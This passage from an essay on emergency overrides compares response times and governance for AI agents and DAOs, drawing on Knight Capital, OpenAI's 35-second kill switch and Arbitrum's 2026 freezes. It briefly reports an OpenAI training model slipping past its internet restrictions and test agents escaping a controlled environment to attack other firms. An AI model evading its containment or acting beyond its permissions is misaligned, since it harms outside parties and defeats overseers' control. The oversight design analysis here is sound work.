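These problems are a reason to stop as little as possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident, with closer monitoring and the isolation of single systems for its lower class of incident and the shutdown of whole networks for its higher class. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which examined 705 attacks on blockchain systems between 2016 and 2026, found modest evidence that narrower interventions do not take longer, even though someone has to work out where to aim them.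 They were slightly faster at the median and did not seem less effective at containing attacks. The time to containment also varied systematically with who had the authority to intervene. People and their programs ran these systems, so the figures do not show how fast anyone can contain an AI agent.

### The cost of each minute

A simple formula puts the parts of an override on one scale:

total loss = damage per minute × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + cost of false alarms

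For Tarnbeck's one incident, with no false alarm, this gives $900 × (4 + 5 + 1), or $9,000. Saving a minute at any of the three stages is worth $900, so the firm should work on whichever is cheapest to shorten. Buying a faster freeze would be a waste here, because execution takes only one of the ten minutes.

The last term limits how far a firm should go. A more sensitive alarm detects trouble sooner but goes off more often for no reason, and removing people from the decision saves time but also removes the check on false alarms. Suppose Tarnbeck expects two real incidents a year, and each needless freeze costs $500 in lost work. With invented figures for three arrangements, the yearly cost would be:

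| Arrangement | Minutes to stop | False stops a year | Cost at $900 a minute | Cost at $9,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious alarm, people decide | 10 | 2 | $19,000 | $181,000 |
| Sensitive alarm, people decide | 7 | 8 | **$16,600** | $130,000 |
| Sensitive alarm, automatic stop | 2 | 40 | $23,600 | **$56,000** |

People should make the decision unless damage is accumulating quickly, in which case software should. The two lower rows cost the same when damage accumulates at $1,600 a minute. The second row would probably get worse over time, because key-holders who keep getting false alarms will take longer to answer.

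Damage per minute is the hardest figure to estimate. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* found that losses follow a power law, with the risk concentrated in a few enormous thefts. A firm that has had only small incidents would therefore set the figure far too low if it used their average. The study also includes the standing cost of centralisation, which the formula omits. If two people can freeze Tarnbeck's agents, so can anyone who deceives or bribes them. That risk exists even in years when nobody uses the power.

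### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The program followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it acted faster than its supervisors could, and the case has an unusually full public record. This account comes from the findings in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

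Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function relied on a counter to stop trading once an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading after the orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 orders led to more than four million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning. It eventually lost over $460 million.

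Knight's loss averaged $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, though it did not grow quite evenly because it came from the positions Knight had built up.

Most of the delay came after Knight's staff had noticed that something was wrong. From 8.01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. But when the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up. They could not tell what was causing it, because their monitoring tool did not display the limits for each account, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy.

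The decision took most of the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the cause while the program went on trading. One attempted repair made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. If, for illustration, this happened after 20 minutes and raised the rate of loss eightfold, the first 20 minutes would account for only $42 million of the $460 million lost.

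Knight's staff could have decided whether to disconnect the program before they understood the fault, by comparing the cost of a needless halt with the cost of waiting. If a needless halt would have cost $5 million, and finding the cause would have taken another ten minutes at $10.2 million a minute, halting at once was worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeded about 5 per cent. Staff could not have known the exact rate of loss, but a position growing by over $100 million a minute would have justified a high estimate.

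With an automatic limit, Knight's staff would not have had to make that choice. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. At the average rate, the position passed $2 million in less than a second. If losses had stayed proportional to the position, a working limit would have reduced them to about $140,000. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

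### Thirty-five seconds, starting from the order

AI companies can now stop their own models quickly once someone gives the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system called Control Room that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds. At the purchasing agent's rate of spending, a 35-second delay would cost Tarnbeck $525.

Raj (2026) describes the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job receives an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a person marks its number as terminated, and the engines then refuse all its requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking every time. OpenAI is trying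 to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the stop in the inference engines because a stop command in the code for individual jobs might fail, as researchers write that code and change it often. A job can keep running after termination, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, but it gets nothing more from the model. If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request. Disabling Control Room is therefore not a way to escape it, but any failure also halts harmless work.

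The system covers only OpenAI's research. Tarnbeck could build a smaller version by routing all its agents' model requests and payments through one gateway that the key-holders control. A fault in the gateway would stop all 200 agents, so the firm would want a backup.

Execution is only one of the three times in the formula, and an episode from September 2026 shows that it may matter little. An OpenAI model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room would have helped with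 the failed stop, but not with deciding what to do.

An organisation can set a rule in advance for doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the September episode, sets one for the company's most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden that Knight's staff faced, because doubt now leads to a pause. If the September alert was in that class, the teams should have paused the activity about two hours before anyone did.

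OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. An incident that used all of both half-hours would last an hour before the 35 seconds began. At the rate Knight's program lost money, that hour would have cost more than $600 million, although research models do not lose money in that way. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the models it watches. The harm from false alarms is unknown because, as CIOL notes, OpenAI has not published how often it stops jobs or how many of the stops were mistaken.

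An emergency stop can't help until someone notices the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's test agents broke out of a controlled environment in July 2026 and attacked other companies' systems. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI learned of the attack only after one of the targets began tracking it.

The same article in the National Law Review proposes that each firm name a senior person who answers for a highly autonomous system, understands it well enough to know when to step in, and has the authority to pause it. The idea comes from the rules for US stockbrokers. Those rules required Knight's chief executive to certify its controls every year, and the SEC found the 2012 certificate defective. Naming a responsible person therefore achieves little by itself. Tarnbeck's three key-holders are useful because software wakes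 them and their signatures take effect.

### Larger majorities for longer emergencies

People who hold emergency powers may be slow to give them up. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed a remedy for national governments responding to terrorist attacks. A government could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 per cent majority, the following two 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

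As the threshold for extending the emergency rises, a smaller minority can end it, so a government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers sparingly. Legislators who supported the first extension can oppose the third without appearing careless about the danger. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents, because a government that needs votes would be tempted to hide its mistakes.

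The idea has a partial precedent in South Africa, where a simple majority can approve the first extension but later ones need 60 per cent. Ackerman considers this too weak for a country where one party regularly wins large majorities. At the time, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely by itself.

Tarnbeck has a similar problem with its founder and first engineer, who hold 45 and 15 per cent of the tokens. The table adapts Ackerman's steps to a firm, with three days for the key-holders and two weeks for each extension:

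| Stage | Support needed | Smallest group by tokens | Smallest group by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three days | Two key-holders | no vote | no vote |
| First extension | Over 50% | Founder and engineer | 7 of 12 |
| Second extension | 60% | Founder and engineer | 8 of 12 |
| Third extension | 70% | Founder, engineer and 3 others | 9 of 12 |
| Later extensions | 80% | Founder, engineer and 5 others | 10 of 12 |

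With token voting, the founder and the engineer could extend an emergency beyond four weeks without anyone else's support. The founder could also end one alone from the second extension onwards, even if the frozen agent was working on the founder's own project. Voting by person prevents both.

The rising thresholds measure support for the emergency, not whether the danger has passed. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for ending emergencies after a fixed time whatever the conditions, but an 80 per cent threshold can have the same effect if a fifth of the voters refuse to extend the emergency. At Tarnbeck, a failed vote would put a faulty purchasing agent back to work. The firm can avoid this by using its ordinary powers during the freeze. A simple majority could permanently cut the agent's permissions, and the emergency could then lapse safely.

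### The Cincinnatus proposal

The Roman Republic limited emergency power with a fixed term. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, its chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three centuries, none of whom stayed beyond the limit. According to tradition, Cincinnatus was a farmer who became dictator, won a war and returned to his fields.

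In 2026 Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, proposed a version for organisations that humans and AI systems govern together. Two bodies would have to declare the emergency, each by a two-thirds majority. Software would then pick one person or AI system at random from a sealed list of 7 to 20 approved candidates and issue a cryptographic key called the Cincinnatus Token. The holder could give orders for 72 hours but could not change the charter, alter the records or extend the term. Every order would go on a permanent public record. When the key expired, all orders would lapse, and the holder would have to answer to an inquiry within 24 hours.

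Assis wants the safeguards to work regardless of the holder's character, and an expiring key does that better than a promise to resign. Choosing the holder at random also makes it hard to bribe them beforehand. But a random holder may know little about the fault, and the key's expiry doesn't recover money the holder has already sent away.

The declaration is slow too. If the two bodies needed six hours to meet and vote, Tarnbeck's purchasing agent would have spent $324,000 by then. Anyone who votes for an emergency also loses their other posts until the inquiry reports. This discourages necessary declarations as well as needless ones, and it would remove at least two-thirds of both bodies in the middle of a crisis. Orders expire no later than the key, so a dangerous agent would be free to act again at hour 72 unless somebody had dealt with it by then.

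Nobody has tried the scheme. Assis acknowledges that it can't be deployed today and that the thresholds for declaring an emergency, which will determine how often anyone uses the power, are still undecided. Assis developed the design in debates with five AI systems and thinks this contributed to its quality, but such debates can't replace a trial with money at stake.

### When the emergency route is the weak point

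In April 2022 Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost about $182 million through its emergency procedure. Ordinary proposals took about a week. The emergency route let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after one day, so that members could repair faults quickly.

Three rules, each of which makes an organisation faster in a real emergency, together made the emergency route the easiest way to rob the DAO. The DAO counted the votes people held at the time, however briefly they had held them, so a person with temporary control of two-thirds of the votes could decide alone. There was no further delay in which others could object. A proposal passed by the emergency route could also do anything an ordinary one could, including moving the members' money.

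Counting only the votes that members held when voting opened, as Arbitrum does in its ordinary votes, would have closed the gap that the attacker used. Limiting what the emergency route can do protects against more kinds of attack. Tarnbeck's key-holders can freeze spending but cannot move money. If thieves obtained two of the three keys and stopped all 200 agents for three days, at a cost of, say, $10,000 a day, the firm would lose $30,000. If the same two keys could also move money, the whole $4 million would be at risk.

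An emergency body that can only stop a program cannot resolve every emergency. If an attacker has found a fault in a program that holds money, freezing the program protects the money temporarily, but someone still has to repair the fault. Some organisations accept the extra risk of letting their emergency body change software, as Arbitrum does with its Security Council. A body that can change software needs more signatures to act than one that can only pause it. Tarnbeck could let two people freeze an agent but require all three, and a member of the council, to install a repair without a vote.

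### The report afterwards

Whoever ends the emergency and the members who vote on ratification need to know what happened. The report should at least state when the harm began, when the first alarm was raised, when the decision was made and when the harm stopped. These times show which stage was slow. Staff should copy the logs before rolling anything back, because a rollback can destroy the evidence.

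The key-holders should supply facts but not write the report, since their own conduct is under review. Ackerman would give the final inquiry to a committee with an opposition majority and require a public report within a year. At Tarnbeck, the council's two outsiders could investigate and report in a week. The 24-hour deadline that Assis proposes for the inquiry works for deciding whether to keep a freeze, but it is probably too short for finding a cause. The SEC published its findings on Knight more than 14 months after the event.

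Software can do part of this work. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks after each step whether an AI agent has caused an incident. If so, the agent uses its own tools to stop the harm and restore a safe state, then helps write a rule to prevent a repeat. The system checks the agent's later plans against that rule. At Tarnbeck, the rule might forbid renting more than ten servers without a project number. But the agent that caused the incident helps write the rule, which may be too narrow to prevent the next incident or so broad that it blocks good work. A person should approve each new rule, as with any other change to an agent's permissions.

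### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make a human override compulsory for some AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

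The article applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These are AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and systems for uses the Act lists, which include hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. If Tarnbeck operated in the EU, its coding agents would normally not be high-risk. A manager agent that assigned work to the 12 staff based on their behaviour or personal traits probably would be, because the Act lists that use under employment.

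None of this is in force yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and the law firm VdA says they apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the EU wanted the technical standards to be ready first.

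Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no maximum time for stopping the system. A provider could install a button that works in one second while the organisation using the system takes 45 minutes to decide to press it. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Awareness may not be enough, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped few dangerous commands after fifty prompts.

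### Where one firm's override stops

Every override described so far works on agents that the organisation controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government that examines what happens when agents from different organisations interact. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone, an ability they call unilateral reach. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and each loses that reach. In *open environments*, such as the public internet, agents interact with no central authority.

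Tarnbeck's server loop cost little to stop because the firm paid in advance. If the purchasing agent had instead ordered on credit from a cloud company's sales agent, the key-holders could have frozen their own agent in ten minutes, but the sales agent would have kept supplying servers and charging for them. Only the cloud company could have stopped it. If its staff had taken three hours to respond, the bill would have grown by another $162,000. In such cases, the execution time in the formula includes the time another organisation takes to notice, decide and act.

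Organisations in a federated setting can agree on this beforehand. A contract between Tarnbeck and the cloud company could state that orders lapse as soon as Tarnbeck withdraws its agent's credentials, name a person on each side who answers the phone at night, and cap what Tarnbeck owes for orders placed during an incident. Reid and colleagues stress that such controls depend on shared rules, so a firm should find out how far its control extends before it deploys an agent.

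In an open environment, Tarnbeck may not know who runs the agent its own agent is dealing with. It can block messages, cancel its own agent's keys and complain to whoever hosts the other agent, but it cannot make that agent stop. If a loss there could be large and permanent, the firm would do better to keep its agents out, or to give them so little money and access that it would hardly need an override.

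## From emergency freeze to vote to court: Arbitrum in 2026

In 2026 Arbitrum's Security Council twice moved stolen cryptocurrency out of a thief's account without a vote. Each time, the DAO's members then had to decide who should receive it, and a court became involved. The cases are evidence of how an override, a vote and the law interact when millions of dollars are at stake. Because the decision-makers were human, the cases provide no direct evidence about AI agents.

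### Nine signatures

Token holders elect the council's 12 members in groups of six. Nine members' signatures are enough to change the network's core contracts immediately, whereas an ordinary proposal takes at least 42 days. Unlike Tarnbeck's key-holders, the council can therefore replace the programs that determine who controls which funds.

The council's notice of the first freeze, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how it used this power. Normally ether (ETH) leaves an account only when someone signs with the account's private key, which the thief held. The council bypassed this requirement by temporarily changing the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. It added a function that could send a message as if from any address, and used it to send one as if from the thief's address, which moved the ETH to a new address. It then restored the original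 contract.

All three steps ran in a single transaction that would either succeed completely or have no effect, so nobody else could use the extra function in between. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can move the ETH from the new address. The word "freeze" understates the action, because the council moved the money from one account to another.

### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have committed to helping run Ethereum and related services. People can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge, a program that locks tokens on one chain and issues equivalents on another. KelpDAO's bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that each message between chains was genuine. On 18 April an attacker got a false message past that verifier and took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

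| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Attacker | Steals 116,500 rsETH |
| 20 April | Security Council | Freezes 30,766 ETH |
| 25 April | Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others | Propose releasing the ETH to a recovery fund |
| 1 May | Creditors of North Korea | Serve a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO" |
| 4 May | Aave LLC | Asks a court to lift the notice |
| By 8 May | Token holders | Back the release in a non-binding poll |
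| 8 May | Federal court in New York | Allows a binding vote and a transfer to Aave LLC |
| 11 May | Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others | Amend the proposal to match the order |
| 28 May | Token holders | Finish the binding vote, which passes |

The attacker quickly used the stolen rsETH as collateral to borrow from Aave, a lending service. EtherWorld's *Aave to Release 30,765 ETH for rsETH Recovery Moves to Vote* (2026) puts the deposit at 89,567 rsETH and the loan at 82,650 WETH, a tradeable form of ether. The collateral had lost much of its backing, so Aave's lenders faced losses too. Estimates of this bad debt range from about $190 million to $230 million.

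Some of the proceeds, about $71 million in ETH, ended up on Arbitrum, where the council froze them on the evening of 20 April, about two days after the theft. The council's notice gives the time of the freeze as 11.26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but that must be a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) came out at 12.26 am on 21 April.

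The transaction fitted into one Ethereum block, and most of the two days went on finding out what had happened and deciding what to do. Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Nine of the 12 members voted yes, which is the number the rules require, so the other three may not have needed to sign. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) instead interprets the count as a sign of how divided the council was. The council said it had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity.

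The attacker could have moved the ETH at any time during those two days, so the freeze succeeded partly because the attacker was slow. It is therefore weak evidence that two days is fast enough. One forum member asked the council to publish when it first learned of the theft, because members cannot otherwise tell how much of the delay was detection and how much was debate.

Another commenter, Robby Greenfield, contrasted the council with Aave. In Greenfield's account, Aave's governance could not change its lending limits in time, while about $8 billion in its markets was exposed to a chain of forced sales. Aave's members later approved a plan to liquidate the thief's positions, and the liquidation took place on 6 May, 18 days after the theft. But Aave had a different task from Arbitrum's council. It needed to stop the thief from borrowing, and the council, which took two days to act, would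 also have been too late for that.

### A claim from a third party

The victims seemed to have the only claim to the ETH. On 25 April Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the DAO for a one-time release of the ETH to a joint recovery fund. It would go to a wallet with four signers, three of whom would have to approve any transfer.

While the poll on this proposal was open, a lawyer named Charles Gerstein posted a legal notice in the forum thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*. He represented families who had won US court judgments against North Korea for killings and other acts of terrorism but had never been paid. Unchained puts their claims at more than $877 million before interest. Investigators had linked the theft to the Lazarus Group, a group of North Korean hackers. Gerstein argued that if North Korea was the thief, the ETH was North Korean property and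 North Korea's creditors could take it.

The notice relied on a New York law about people who hold a debtor's property. The recipient may not transfer the property for a year unless a court allows it or the debt is settled sooner, and risks punishment for contempt of court by disobeying. Before the freeze, the notice would have had little practical effect because only the thief could have moved the ETH. By taking the ETH, the council put it under the control of a DAO that cared about American courts.

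Aave LLC, a US company in the Aave group, replied that a thief does not own what he steals and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement. One forum member added that seizing the ETH would make one group of victims pay another. Aave LLC's first argument seems strong, but it is harder to apply here because the council froze ETH rather than the rsETH that was stolen. Even if the stolen tokens still belonged to their original owners, someone has to trace that ownership through the loans, and Aave's lenders may have a claim of their own.

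The poll ended with 90.96 per cent in favour, or 182.2 million votes, as The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports. Almost all the rest abstained. One delegate said they wanted the recovery to succeed but could not support the proposal because of the legal risk.

On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett let the DAO hold a binding vote on sending the ETH to a wallet that Aave LLC controlled. No one who started, voted on or took part in the transfer would breach the notice. But the restraint would still apply to the ETH after the transfer, and Aave LLC would have to hold it until the court or the creditors released it. yyctrader points out in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the order settled the procedure but left open who would finally get the money. The order also left open Aave LLC's demand that the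 creditors put up a $300 million bond.

### Why a court can address a DAO

Two earlier cases in California help explain why Arbitrum DAO's members took the notice seriously, even though the DAO is not a company and the notice named no individual member.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a US financial regulator sued a DAO that ran a trading service. In 2022 a federal court accepted that the regulator could sue it as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose without forming a company. The regulator had delivered the court papers through the DAO's online chat box and forum, much as Gerstein later posted on Arbitrum's forum. Nobody appeared in Ooki DAO's defence, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay a penalty of about $644,000.

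In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and several of its investors. In 2024 another judge of the same court let most of the case proceed. The judge held that, if the man's allegations were true, Lido was a general partnership and three investment firms that had taken part in governing it were partners, which would make them personally liable for its debts. The ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether anyone owed anything.

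Neither decision binds a court in New York, and Ooki DAO lost partly because it did not appear in court. But together they gave Arbitrum's delegates reason to worry that voting for the transfer could cost them their own money. Bankless' *arbitrum dao approves 70m eth release despite court imposed restraining order* warned that members could face unlimited personal liability if the DAO moved the funds too soon.

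According to COINTURK's *ABD mahkemesi, Arbitrum’daki 71 milyon dolarlık dondurulmuş ETH’nin Aave’ye aktarılmasına onay verdi*, the same creditors had already sought a default judgment against another DAO, Railgun, whose software they say North Korean hackers used to launder money. They also argued that an investment company had taken part in running Railgun because it had bought $10 million of governance tokens.

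*DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Travers Smith, puts more weight on control than on legal form. In 2023 an English court ordered the company behind Oasis, another lending application, to recover stolen assets through a flaw in its contracts. The company had never meant to have that ability, but the court could still order the company to use it. Arbitrum's power to intervene was part of its design and was widely known after April. A victim of a later theft could therefore ask a court to order the people behind Arbitrum to use that power.

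### The binding vote

To comply with the order, Aave Labs and colleagues changed the recipient to Aave LLC on 11 May. Their proposal would bar the company from spending, lending or distributing the ETH without legal permission. The Arbitrum Foundation advised the DAO to go ahead.

Tally, the voting site, records 193.12 million tokens in favour, 4,050 against and 16.86 million abstaining, and lists the proposal as executed. Votes in favour and abstentions totalled just under 210 million, short of the old quorum of 217 million. If the members had not changed the quorum rule, the recovery might have stalled for lack of votes despite almost no opposition.

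The votes came from 1,231 addresses, fewer than in any of the eight earlier votes that Tally lists, which drew between 1,560 and 3,435. Fear of liability may have kept some people away, but the order protected voters, and abstentions fell only slightly from about 18 million tokens in the poll. Small holders may also have seen no point in voting when the result was already clear.

A vote against the proposal would have left the ETH frozen, so members could object to the freeze itself only by complaining on the forum or voting for other candidates at the next election. This falls short of full ratification, in which voters can reject what the emergency body did. The default was also the reverse of the one in Ackerman's scheme. Arbitrum's freeze lasted until a majority ended it, whereas Ackerman's emergency measures lapse unless successively larger majorities renew them.

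Defenders can reasonably answer that if the freeze had lapsed, $71 million would have gone back to a thief. A better rule might let the freeze continue but require a separate vote, within a few weeks, on whether the council had used its power properly. Members could then condemn a misuse without returning the money to the thief.

L2BEAT, a research group that monitors networks such as Arbitrum, voted in favour and, in the thread on the binding vote, *[Constitutional] AIP*, denied that a court had forced the DAO's decision. This is true in that the court permitted the transfer without ordering it. But the court had approved only one destination, so members who preferred the original four-signer wallet could not choose it without risking contempt.

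The two-week vote gave people time to check the details. One delegate noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ETH less than the amount stated in the proposal. A developer explained that the difference would cover the network fee, because the fee for this unusual kind of transaction could come only from the account being emptied. The difference was around $100 in a transfer of about $65 million, but the waiting time is meant to let people compare the code with the text in this way.

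Under the standard delays, the ETH could not have moved before about 15 June, eight weeks after the freeze. Meanwhile, some Aave users kept paying interest on loans they could not easily close, and by the time of the vote the ETH had lost about $6 million in value. Aave Labs and colleagues planned to borrow replacement funds to shorten the wait for victims.

### A repair in May

While the vote on the frozen ETH was still open, the council used its emergency powers again, this time to address a fault in the voting system. Its second notice, also called *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains that an approved constitutional proposal travels over a bridge from Arbitrum to a timelock contract on Ethereum, which accepts it because the bridge has permission to submit proposals. A missing check meant that anyone could have sent a message that made the bridge give up this permission.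 The DAO could still have voted, but no constitutional decision would have taken effect, including the transfer of the frozen ETH.

The Arbitrum Foundation told the council about the flaw at 00.24 British time on 22 May. The repair was ready at 18.10 on 24 May, and the council signed and carried it out 40 minutes later. Signing took about 1 per cent of the 66 hours between warning and repair.

Speed mattered less here than in April. No funds were at risk, and a malicious message would have had to wait seven days on the bridge, a delay that also slows ordinary votes. The council could have stopped the message during that time. Even if an attacker had sent one when the council learned of the flaw, the repair would have been finished with about four days left.

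The repair was also much narrower than the freeze. It made the bridge reject one specific message and left a proper fix for a later software upgrade. An emergency body with the power to change code can keep its changes small, and here the smallest sufficient change was easy to find.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October thieves emptied wallets belonging to the exchange Binance. At 00.08 UTC on 30 October the Security Council froze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, by the same method as in April. This was its second freeze of the year and its third use of emergency powers. It acted within about a day, faster than in April, perhaps because it now had a tested procedure and a precedent.

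| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Thieves | Steal from Binance's wallets |
| 30 October | Security Council | Freezes the ETH and ARB on Arbitrum |
| 5 November | Binance | Proposes their return |
| 9 November | Arbitrum Foundation | Confirms that Binance controls the receiving address |
| 18 November | Abu Dhabi court | Issues an injunction covering frozen assets |
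| 2 December | Token holders | Reach the quorum in the binding vote |
| 4 December | Token holders | Scheduled end of voting |
| 22 December | Arbitrum's contracts | Earliest date for the transfer |

The stolen ARB carried voting rights. If the thieves had delegated 74.6 million tokens to themselves, they would have held almost half of the quorum for a constitutional proposal and many times the one million tokens needed to submit one. The freeze therefore protected the DAO's elections as well as Binance's customers. If Binance gets the tokens back, it could become a large voter, although it has promised to use the recovered assets to cover its customers' losses.

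CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million tokens had backed the return by 2 December, above the quorum of 150 million. That quorum is the lowest the rules allow, which implies that members had delegated at most 300 million tokens, at least 48 million fewer than when they adopted the new formula. The minimum was meant for a period of lower participation, which the DAO reached within a year.

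Binance drew on the legal lessons of April when it wrote its proposal. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* sets out the terms. Nobody may deliver the assets while a court order forbids it. Binance must keep them separate while legal proceedings continue, and give them up if a court decides they belong to someone else. It must also cover the legal costs, without limit, of the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. Delegates asked for the same protection in April but were not covered then, and this proposal does not cover them either.

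In New York, a third party tried to use the court to stop the victims from getting the money, whereas in Abu Dhabi the victim, Binance, brought the case itself. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance won a worldwide freezing order against the unknown thieves. Binance can serve the order on the blockchain and keeps a list of some 26,000 addresses linked to the theft, which it can extend as the money moves.

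The injunction of 18 November nevertheless complicates Binance's own recovery, because it names the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets. The proposal also forbids a binding vote while an order prevents the transfer. The transfer may therefore need the court's permission as well as a vote in favour. On the standard timetable, Binance would have submitted the proposal on about 17 November, a day before the injunction. The court scheduled a further hearing for 1 December, and any restriction still in force could keep the assets frozen beyond 22 December.

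North Korea's creditors could also try again, since investigators have attributed this theft to North Korean hackers too. Nothing in the New York court's May order would prevent them.

### Who may move other people's money

People on the forum disagreed about the power the council had revealed, though few argued that it should have let the April thief keep the ETH. Its defenders said the council is accountable because token holders elect it, it publishes what it does, and it cannot decide where frozen money goes. One commenter called this arrangement a middle path between a DAO with no emergency procedure and a few administrators who answer to nobody.

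Greenfield, who supported the freeze, objected that the power had no built-in limit. The function that let the council impersonate the thief would have let it impersonate anyone. The council removed the function afterwards, but nine members could restore it at any time. In April the council chose to use its power with restraint, but a future council might choose differently.

Critics also asked for written criteria on which events justify a freeze, whether the police can request one, what the council must disclose and how soon a vote must follow. These questions are easy to put off while cases are as clear as the two thefts, which were both large and public, with an identifiable victim. A disputed contract, a hacked account with two claimants or a government's request to freeze a dissident's savings would be much harder, and members would then have to write the rules during the dispute. For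 this reason, a delegate in the May vote called for a standing policy on frozen assets.

Elections are a blunt check on such decisions. *26 May, 2026* (2026), a summary of Arbitrum's votes, records that the results of an election for six council seats took effect in late May. Voters can remove members whose judgement they distrust, but an election does not return anyone's money, and votes are weighted by tokens. The tiers also overlap. Green, who helped freeze the ETH in April, was also a delegate and publicly supported the return of Binance's assets in November. Certora, a security firm, was to be one of the four signers of the original recovery wallet and won a seat on the council that spring. Neither overlap is improper, but each means that fewer independent people check a decision than the number of tiers suggests.

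Emergency freezes would pose the greatest risk to innocent people. Travers Smith warns that investigators might trace stolen assets to the wrong address. If the council froze someone's savings by mistake, the owner would need either nine signatures from the same council or a vote lasting at least six weeks to recover them. Starting that vote would require the backing of a million delegated tokens, which Aave and Binance could easily get but an ordinary user might not. Arbitrum could reduce the risk by allowing a quick appeal to people outside the council, who could order the return of assets to an owner with a good claim.

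A council with this much power is also a target. On 1 April, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO theft, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on another blockchain. They had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then obtained advance approvals from Drift's security council, used them to take control of the exchange and withdrew the funds in twelve minutes. Arbitrum's requirement of nine signatures makes the same trick harder, but it also slows the response to real emergencies.

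### If some of the members were AI agents

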